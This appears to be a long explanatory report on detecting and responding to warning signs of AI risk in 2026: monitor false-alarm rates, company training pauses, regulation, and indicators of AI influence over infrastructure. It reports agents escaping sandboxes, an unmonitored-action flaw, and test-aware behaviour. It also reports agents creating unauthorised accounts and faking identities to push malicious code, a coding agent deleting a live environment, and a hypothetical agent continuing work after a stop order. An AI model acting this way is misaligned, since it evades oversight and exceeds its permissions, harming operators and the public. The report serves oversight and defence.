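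Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Someone who investigated 100 flags would still have a 41% chance of finding no real one. Both could come to believe from experience that the alarm means nothing. Airports face the same problem with baggage scanners, and some project fake images of weapons onto the screen so that screeners regularly see what they are looking for.

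Dismissing the flags would still be a mistake if a dangerous session did more than 112 times as much harm as a needless stop. But somebody has to pay for the stops or the investigations. At half an hour per flag, investigating the flags from the million sessions would take about 5,000 hours. Three people could do that in a year, but a company that ran a million sessions a day would need more than 600 people.

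A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table below, the two monitors have the same error rates, and staff hear about a session only if both flag it.

| Monitors | Dangerous sessions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two that err independently | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

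Nearly all the benefit of using two monitors depends on their errors being independent. Two monitors that both read an agent's written reasoning tend to misread the same sentences, so it would be better to pair one of them with a check on network traffic. But with two monitors, nine more dangerous sessions go undetected, because a miss by either one is enough to let a session through.

The reliability of an alert depends as much on the setting as on the monitor. If 1 session in 100 were dangerous, as might happen in a hacking test full of tasks that no model can solve, 48% of the single monitor's flags would be correct. The same alert can therefore justify an immediate stop in one part of a company but little or no response in another.

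OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Later stages can remove false alarms, but they can't catch a dangerous session that the detectors never passed on.

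The 90% figure would also be too high for agents that try to avoid the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

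### Three disasters that came with warnings

Official inquiries into older disasters describe how competent people overlooked or explained away warnings. Seven astronauts died on 28 January 1986 when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber O-rings sealed poorly in the cold. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' advice.

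Gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called what followed the "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle returned safely despite O-ring damage, engineers and managers took that as evidence that such damage was acceptable. On Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules but gradually came to accept more risk.

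They also had data that pointed to the danger. The commission counted heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Managers had missed the pattern because they compared only the flights with damage. A company could make the same mistake if it studies its agents' incidents but ignores the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

In the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the problem was an alarm that failed silently. A joint task force of the two governments found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working at 14:14, nearly two hours before the failures began to spread across the region. The operators didn't know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. FirstEnergy's computer staff were dealing with failed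 servers but didn't make clear to the operators that the alarms weren't working. Meanwhile, three major power lines failed after touching overgrown trees, and the operators discounted phone calls from outside the company reporting signs of trouble.

Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's systems sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Nobody had the job of reading them. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. Within about 45 minutes of the opening, old code on the eighth server had set off millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers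 that had been working correctly.

All three have echoes in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's staff had several warnings and kept running the tests.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards. Nobody held an inquiry into launches that went well despite an engineer's worries, so we can't learn from these cases how often a dismissed warning turns out to be right.

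Unlike the O-rings and Knight's server, AI agents may also respond to the people overseeing them. They may recognise a test and behave better during it, and OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet after the company had closed the old ones. Repairs that would have ended the older problems may therefore work only temporarily for AI.

In other ways, AI developers have it easier. Agents often write down their plans, which gives developers a record to check that power lines don't provide. Developers can also stop a training run, keep a copy and start again the next week, whereas NASA couldn't call back a shuttle in flight. A false alarm during development is therefore less disruptive than one on the launch pad, so companies can stop more often. They lose this advantage once users such as hospitals can't get through a normal day without the system.

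### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did act on warnings, sometimes within hours. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and that same day shut down the service that supplied its training runs with containers (isolated spaces for running code). Longer interruptions followed.

| Company | What it interrupted | For how long | Reason it gave |
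|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, by 18 August | The break-in, and signs that a coming model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An agent's escape in September |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests |
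| Anthropic | Training of its next base model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Shelving the model didn't stop development for long, since AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

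Anthropic's delay of model training is the best evidence that a company can act before something goes wrong. In September, Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

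*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That's fair from Anthropic's competitive position, but for a government that needs 18 months to respond, six weeks is about a thirteenth of the time it needs. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks.

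Outsiders can't easily check such a delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic also kept releasing new products in the meantime. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

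Amodei also announced an experimental rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that safety work is exempt and that the company decides what counts as safety work. The wait would make a six-month round of self-improvement about 8% longer but would triple the length of a one-week round, so the rule would slow an intelligence explosion much more than ordinary progress.

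OpenAI had paused training to make repairs, so its return to training on 1 October isn't in itself evidence that it ignored the warning. It set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that take some effort may remain. The public didn't learn until 23 October that training had resumed, so nobody outside the company could object in time.

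thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a broader criticism. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its rivals. thezvi replies that the company is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". On that view, a six-week delay is a small correction to a speed that the company helps to set.

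### What governments did

US states have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require such reports within 72 hours.

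These deadlines would help authorities respond sooner once a company discovers an incident, but would not speed up the discovery itself. They also apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. California's definition focuses mainly on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an agent quietly reading a stranger's database.

The federal response is weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord to "self-police" AI development through internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signing came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is fast for a government, but a binding law would have taken longer.

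Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power will soon shift. Politicians are also arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

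The premise that institutions act slowly therefore fits governments better than companies. But the companies' fastest responses came after agents had broken into somebody's systems or escaped, and lasted days or weeks. Only government action, which comes more slowly, could bind a company that would rather not stop.

### Deciding before the warning arrives

One remedy is to settle the response in advance. In a threshold commitment, a company states what step it will take, such as tightening security or halting training, if its model shows a certain ability. This shortens *R* because the company has already decided what to do. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such measures remain voluntary.

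OpenAI's experience in August is encouraging because a safety threshold led to disruptive action within days of an uncertain test result. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. On 18 August, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the rules.

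The hard part is deciding where to set the threshold for action. If a response takes *R* months and horizons double every *T* months, the threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of 2^(*R*/*T*). Suppose agents become dangerous at a 40-hour horizon, and horizons double every four months. A company that needs six months to prepare should act at about 14 hours. A government that needs 18 months should act at less than two hours, when almost every agent is harmless and the rule will look absurd. Slow institutions therefore have to accept many more false alarms.

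Current tests can't always show whether a model has passed a threshold that would trigger a pause. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, too wide to show whether the model had passed a 14-hour threshold. A cautious rule would compare the top of the interval with the threshold. That would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a more precise result might let them avoid a pause.

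OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says OpenAI would base these limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

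Perplexity improves smoothly, and a developer can measure it during training. But companies could compare their figures only if they used the same text and adjusted for their different tokenizers. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect gains from a better harness. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

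The most serious objection to threshold commitments is that companies move the thresholds. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still delayed training nine months later, so a company can act without a promise. But the new condition removes the protection when competition is closest and a company is most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

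OpenAI's proposed limits "can evolve" as confidence in safety techniques and human abilities grow, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Some change is reasonable, since better safeguards can make an old limit unnecessary. The danger is the drift that Vaughan described, in which people treat each model that exceeds a limit without causing a disaster as a reason to raise the limit. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but the company itself decides what is unacceptable.

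Companies could make thresholds harder to change by applying any change only to models they haven't started to train, and by letting an outside body judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR already disagrees with Anthropic about one such judgment. Competition would still push companies to loosen their rules. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A law applying the same threshold to every company would remove much of that pressure, at least within one country.

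The default when nobody makes a decision also matters. At the hospital, a permission that lapses after 90 days protects patients even if the committee forgets to meet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts also makes stopping the default, but someone still has to carry out the stop.

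## Signs that an AI system is gaining influence over critical infrastructure

An AI system's influence over infrastructure can grow while its test scores stay the same, so a threshold based on those scores can miss it. Evidence of this influence is in more ordinary records, such as permissions, approvals, training logs, server accounts and contracts. Most of these belong to the organisations that run the infrastructure, or to their suppliers.

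### Escaped agents and installed agents

Where to look for signs depends on how an AI system gained its influence. *Signals in the Noise*, by Bollinger and colleagues, draws on 14 expert interviews to describe two cases. In the first, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power elsewhere. In the second, an organisation lawfully installs an agent, which then goes beyond its intended role. Bollinger and colleagues would favour spending on detection of the second case in the near term, because current systems already have the abilities it requires.

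An escaped agent has to find its own computing power, so it may leave traces that outsiders can find, such as unexpected network connections or payments. An agent installed by an organisation already has the computing power it needs and approved access, so outsiders may see only the after-effects, such as a ministry buying from fewer and fewer suppliers, or repeated contract amendments that expand the system's job.

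*Signals in the Noise* lists 12 observable traces and rates each for feasibility and value. Conversations that users post online score highly on both, and the Loss of Control Observatory already collects them. Round-the-clock activity has little value because it is easy to imitate. Unexpected outside connections would be very informative, but people without a regulator's powers can rarely see them.

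Nobody has tested this framework on confirmed cases of lost control. It came out on 23 June 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks later fits its ratings fairly well. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden connections in May, while the public learned of the attack only when Hugging Face announced it. This is weak support for the framework, since almost any list of traces would include forbidden connections.

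In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe five "risk dynamics" in how problems spread once AI is part of critical infrastructure: new abilities for attackers and defenders, entry points through data and suppliers, spread between connected systems, loss of effective control, and limits on an organisation's capacity to respond. In their example, an attacker tampers with a source that a power company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and other software reuses the wrong information. The example is hypothetical and the framework comes from a review of published work, so neither shows how often this happens.

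### How much AI is already there

Public data on AI in critical infrastructure is patchy. Most of it records whether an organisation uses AI, which is less informative than knowing what the AI is allowed to do without human approval.

Finance has some of the better data on AI use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK firms in 2024 and found that 75% already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In health care, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in the journal Health Affairs in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Only 61% of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026.

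Official guidance for sectors such as power and water describes typical uses of AI but does not count them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. According to the guidance, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for instance to spot early signs of a fault, and language models on business networks. If so, a language model is much more likely to help with paperwork such as maintenance plans than to control equipment directly.

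The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by agencies from five countries, states that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but gives no figures. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If both statements apply to the same organisations, many may already be ignoring the advice.

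Operators may not know how much AI is in use at their facilities. Suppliers now build it into some industrial devices, and staff may use a public chatbot without permission, a practice Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. CISA's voluntary guidance recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features, and an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

### Six signs and how to check them

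Each of the signs below can have a harmless cause, so an operator needs a way to tell growing influence from ordinary change.

| Sign | What to measure | Who holds the data | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems and credentials the agent can use, compared with those somebody approved | IT security staff, cloud provider | A new task needed a new permission | Match each change to a dated approval and remove unused permissions |
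| Authority | Consequential actions that no person reviewed first | Operator's control and workflow logs | Managers chose to automate tasks that are easy to undo | Sort actions by the harm a mistake would do and compare them with written limits |
| Dependence | Time since staff last ran a full shift without the system, and how it went | Operations and training managers | Staff replaced the old procedure with another backup | Switch the system off in a drill |
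| Persistence | Copies, accounts, scheduled jobs and computing power that nobody approved | IT staff, cloud provider, vendor | An engineer forgot to delete a test copy | Find its creator, delete it and see whether it returns |
| Weakening oversight | Review times and override rates | Whoever runs the review software | The advice improved, or the cases got easier | Plant known errors |
| Shared exposure | Number of operators whose work would stop if one model failed | Suppliers, and regulators that can question them | Operators share a supplier but keep separate backups | Hold a joint exercise without that supplier |

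### Access and authority

Operators can't count an agent's actions unless they can identify them. CISA therefore recommends that logs give AI systems an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents, which operators should regularly compare with the agents that are running. Operators should refuse access to any agent that isn't in the registry, and log every change of privilege.

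An agent can still do more than its list of permissions shows. If the hospital's assistant isn't permitted to order drugs, but a pharmacy agent carries out every request it sends, then in practice the assistant can order drugs. The same guidance describes an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad permissions and checks them only when the agent is installed. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent. Operators should test chains of requests as well as individual permissions.

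An AI system can gain authority over important decisions while the overall share of its actions that go unreviewed barely changes. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant sends 9,900 appointment reminders a month, which nobody reviews, and makes 100 bed allocations, which a nurse always reviews. If the nurse stops reviewing them, the unreviewed share rises only from 99% to 100%, even though the assistant now has the final say on every bed. Counting high-harm actions, such as bed allocations, separately would reveal the change.

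Officials recommend similar limits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the five-country guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before a system reset or the deletion of critical records. For physical equipment, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The approval log also needs checking, because some software carries out an action if nobody objects within a minute and may then record the lack of objection as approval. An auditor can look for approvals recorded after the action began or at an hour when nobody was on duty.

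### Dependence on the system

Operators can become more dependent on an AI system even if its access and authority stay the same, because staff forget how to work without it. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. It recommends training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. It also asks operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's performance drops below a safe level.

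Such a threshold is useless if the older system no longer works. Training records are weak evidence that staff can still use it, since a clerk who took a course in February may be unable to run the hospital's booking desk with it in June. Contracts can reveal the problem earlier, because an operator that can't disable a product's AI features without losing the whole product depends on it from the first day.

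### Copies, accounts and connections nobody approved

Unauthorised copies and accounts are the most alarming of the six signs, but they often have ordinary causes. Engineers forget to delete test copies, and cloud software automatically replaces programs that stop. Before deleting an unexplained copy, an IT team should therefore turn off automatic restarts. If the copy still comes back, a person or program is recreating it.

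In an AISI test, agents created accounts without permission. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the 8% rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary agents do this.

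The most confident advice from the interviews in *Signals in the Noise* was to watch network traffic to the companies that run AI models. A cybersecurity director explained that a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised processors. Most agents therefore send each step of their reasoning to one of a few large providers. The director called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

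Checking for connections to AI providers works much better on a network that controls a power station than on an office network, where thousands of legitimate connections may hide a bad one. The power station's network may have no good reason to connect to an AI provider, so a single connection deserves an immediate investigation. This check could still miss an agent that avoids the large AI providers by running an open-weight model on rented processors.

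The interviews also cast doubt on software that looks for unusual behaviour in general. An AI security engineer said of years of attempts to do this on servers and browsers, "we never really succeeded at that". CISA nevertheless recommends such software for industrial equipment. The engineer and CISA may both be right, because a pump's normal behaviour varies much less than an office computer's.

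### Shorter reviews and fewer overrides

When people override an AI system less often, the system may have improved or the people may have stopped checking, and the log looks the same in both cases. AISI's May 2026 report on oversight, which Eurasia Review quotes, drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that today's oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode".

Accepting one piece of bad AI advice rarely looks unusual. In 2026, Amazon disclosed that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user's error spread too far. Whatever the cause, a log of accepted and rejected advice would have shown only a routine acceptance.

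Oversight is weaker still when the AI also supplies the evidence used to judge its work. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation as a control system. Somebody makes decisions, equipment or staff carry them out, and sensors report what is happening, all with some delay. Control can fail even if every part works as its designers intended. If the hospital's assistant allocates the beds and also writes the daily summary of how well the allocation went, the manager has no independent sensor, such as a nurse who counts the empty beds.

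### Many operators with one model

Suppose ten water companies each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, five or more systems fail on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, all ten systems fail together on three or four days a year. Each company's records show the same reliability in both cases, so no company can discover the shared risk by examining itself.

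*Signals in the Noise* notes that a vendor can see patterns across all its customers but has no obligation to disclose them, while each customer sees only its own activity. Two hospitals that buy from rival vendors may still depend on the same model, so a useful inventory of AI products has to record the underlying model and version.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, warned in November 2024 about dependence on outside AI suppliers and concentration among them. In October 2025, it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption. In the UK survey, the top three companies in each category accounted for 44% of the AI model suppliers that firms named and 73% of the cloud suppliers. A joint exercise would show how many firms would have to stop work if one supplier failed, which these figures can't show because some firms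 will have backups.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how hard it can be to agree on what a warning sign means. On 20 February 2026, Reuters cited a Financial Times report that a system used by customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in December. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

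Amazon blames the outage on user error (a role with misconfigured permissions) and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro, the AI coding tool, asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

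*Signals in the Noise* treats the same event as a small example of an installed agent going too far. On that reading, the agent was working as designed when it responded to a routine bug with a drastic solution that nobody had considered before deployment.

These accounts are largely compatible. Excessive permissions are a warning sign under access, and changing a live system without a second person's review is a warning sign under authority. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy on either account. The main disagreement is whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment to fix a small bug. Amazon could help settle that by comparing how often engineers and agents with equally broad permissions make destructive changes.

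The Amazon incident is weak evidence that AI is gaining influence over critical infrastructure, since only a billing tool in one region failed. It is more useful as a warning about who holds the data. The public learned of it about two months later, from a newspaper citing unnamed sources, and Amazon is still the only public source on the permissions involved.

### What a shutdown drill has to show

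A shutdown drill tests whether an agent stops and whether people can carry on without it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" to check that the agent stops. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. Agents that work together need to be tested together, because one may continue a task that another has dropped.

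Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military system in which the screen confirms an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Testers should therefore check records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions instead of relying on the screen, and the agent must not be able to alter those records. They should also cancel credentials and queued jobs rather than rely on an instruction to stop, since a model that recognises a drill may obey only because it is a drill.

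How quickly an operator can stop the system also matters. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. This measure is useful, but it excludes the time before detection, so an operator that takes three weeks to notice a problem and ten minutes to contain it would score very well. Eurasia Review recommends timing the sequence from detection through decision and intervention to confirmation that the intervention worked.

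Averages can hide dangerous cases. If 19 drills take one minute each and the twentieth takes three hours, the average is about ten minutes. An operator with half an hour to prevent damage would meet that limit on average but miss it in one drill out of 20.

### A control room over one year

This example and its figures are invented. In January, a control room that directs power across a region starts using an AI assistant. The assistant recommends switching actions, and operators must approve each one. At first, they accept 70% of its recommendations and spend an average of six minutes on each. By December, they accept 97% and spend an average of 40 seconds. They last practised running the grid by hand in March. They cancelled the June drill because of a heatwave, and nobody arranged another.

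Before concluding that operators have lost control, the supervisor should first check whether the vendor added a lot of routine advice during the year. Suppose operators still take six minutes over each difficult recommendation and accept 70% of them, but take 20 seconds over each routine one and accept 98.7%. If there are 16 routine recommendations for every difficult one, the averages are 40 seconds and 97%, even though operators handle difficult cases as they did before. The supervisor can check this in an afternoon by separating the two kinds of recommendation in the log.

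Suppose the mix hasn't changed. Two very different stories still fit the same acceptance rate:

| | January | December, if trust is earned | December, if checking has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right | 75% | 97.5% | 80% |
| Right advice that operators accept | 91% | 99% | 98% |
| Wrong advice that operators accept | 7% | 10% | 93% |
| All advice that operators accept | 70% | 97% | 97% |
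| Wrong actions approved per 1,000 recommendations | About 18 | 2 or 3 | 186 |

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the assistant has improved or the operators have stopped checking its work. The grid is safer than it was in January if the assistant has improved and the operators still check, but if they have stopped, they approve about ten times as many wrong actions as they did then.

Planted errors can show whether operators still check the AI system's recommendations. Over a month, a supervisor mixes 20 wrong recommendations in with the real ones, while a separate program prevents any of them from reaching the grid. Operators who still check should reject about 18, while those who have stopped should reject one or two. Twenty errors are enough to detect a difference that large, but too few to detect a slow decline, because operators who catch only 80% of errors would still have a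 21% chance of rejecting 18 or more.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Anyone would notice an instruction to shut down the whole region, so a good score on such errors would mean little. It is better to plant mistakes the assistant has made before. The supervisor should also ask an engineer to work through 100 cases in which the assistant's recommendation was accepted, without seeing the recommendations. The engineer will most likely find no errors if the trust is earned, but should find about 19 if checking has stopped.

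The supervisor then switches the assistant off on a mild day, with extra staff present. Suppose the operators have 30 minutes before they must make grid decisions that the assistant would normally recommend. In two versions of this drill, the assistant loses its access within two minutes. In the first, the operators are running the grid by hand after 15 minutes. In the second, they need 75 minutes, because their only demand forecast came from the assistant and only two of the six remember the manual procedure.

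The two tests measure different parts of the delay. The drill measures only the response time *R*, because everyone in it knows at once that the assistant is off. Planted errors give an idea of the detection lag *D*, because operators who accept 93% of wrong advice may not notice a faulty assistant for days. The operators need both results to know whether *D* + *R* is less than the 30 minutes they have.

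| Planted errors | Shutdown drill | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators catch most | They take over in time | The trust is earned, at least in these conditions | Keep the assistant's current authority and repeat both tests |
| Operators catch most | They take too long | Good judgement, but too much dependence | Restore manual practice before adding permissions |
| Operators miss most | They take over in time | They could take over but may not know when to | Require a second reviewer for high-harm actions |
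| Operators miss most | They take too long | People have lost control in practice | Narrow the assistant's authority and rebuild manual skills |

In the last case, people can't reliably direct or stop the assistant. If it is also acting autonomously in practice, this meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control. Before the tests, the case would have fit Eurasia Review's category of "unverified" control, and the piece argues that such uncertainty should itself lead to a proportionate cut in permissions.

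If a supervisor refuses to run a drill without the AI's advice because it's too dangerous, that is evidence that the operators depend on the system. It is safer to start in a simulator, then switch off the advice for one part of the region, and only later for all of it. Even 12 successful monthly drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. A drill on a mild day with extra staff also can't show what two operators would do at night in a storm.

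## The US outages of November 2026 and the question of AI's role

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, faults at six large organisations interrupted email, flights, payments and a classified government network in the United States. Some officials suggested that AI was involved. No public evidence shows that an AI system caused any of the failures or controlled the equipment. The episode does help with the narrower question of whether anyone could tell if AI had caused such a failure.

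### Six failures in six days

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook email and related services, for 23 hours 50 minutes | A dormant software defect, extra traffic and missing server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional centres, which halted departures until 8:15 pm Eastern time | A router installation that flooded the network |
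| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and online banking, from morning to evening | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Flight check-in system | A technical fault in its own systems |
| 17 November | Apple | Services including Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Published figures for the flight halt differ because they count different things. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives the FAA's total for 13 November as about 12,462 cancellations, against 9,132 from the tracking service FlightAware. Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues report in *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA ground stop* that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave a similar total, which included private flights. The often-quoted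 figure of 18,000 covers three days. Some of these flights would have been cancelled anyway, since 3.4% is a normal cancellation rate (Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026)).

Microsoft has given the most detailed explanation, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. In July, a fix for the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365 introduced a defect, which did no visible harm for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto those servers, which also carried email. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already offline. When US usage peaked, the defect made overloaded servers stop responding. Their work passed to the remaining servers, which failed too, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped. Microsoft's tests had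 missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

A technician from L3Harris, an FAA contractor, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through", Bedford told Congress (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). That set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line, and controllers' radar and radio links became unreliable.

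JPMorgan blamed the outage on a bug in its own hardware systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* adds that an FBI official traced the trouble to software the bank had released that morning. Customers of other banks complained too, mostly because they were sending money to or from Chase, so one fault looked like a failure of the whole banking system.

### The suggestion that AI did it

On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News he was "98%" certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that in the same interview he passed on a suggestion from someone in the technology industry, whom he would not name, that AI programs were writing code to repair old systems and that each repair caused further changes until the systems were overwhelmed. Mullin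 said the idea "kind of makes sense to me", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026). *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that a day later he blamed ageing computer systems.

Mullin could rule out an attack and suspect AI without contradicting himself, because an agent that an organisation has installed and authorised can break things even if nobody has intruded. He said that officials had seen no suspicious traffic and no footprints going in or out, but an authorised agent wouldn't leave any, so their absence doesn't help show whether AI was involved. Four days is also a short time in which to rule out an attack, given that companies took weeks or months to notice some of the year's break-ins by agents.

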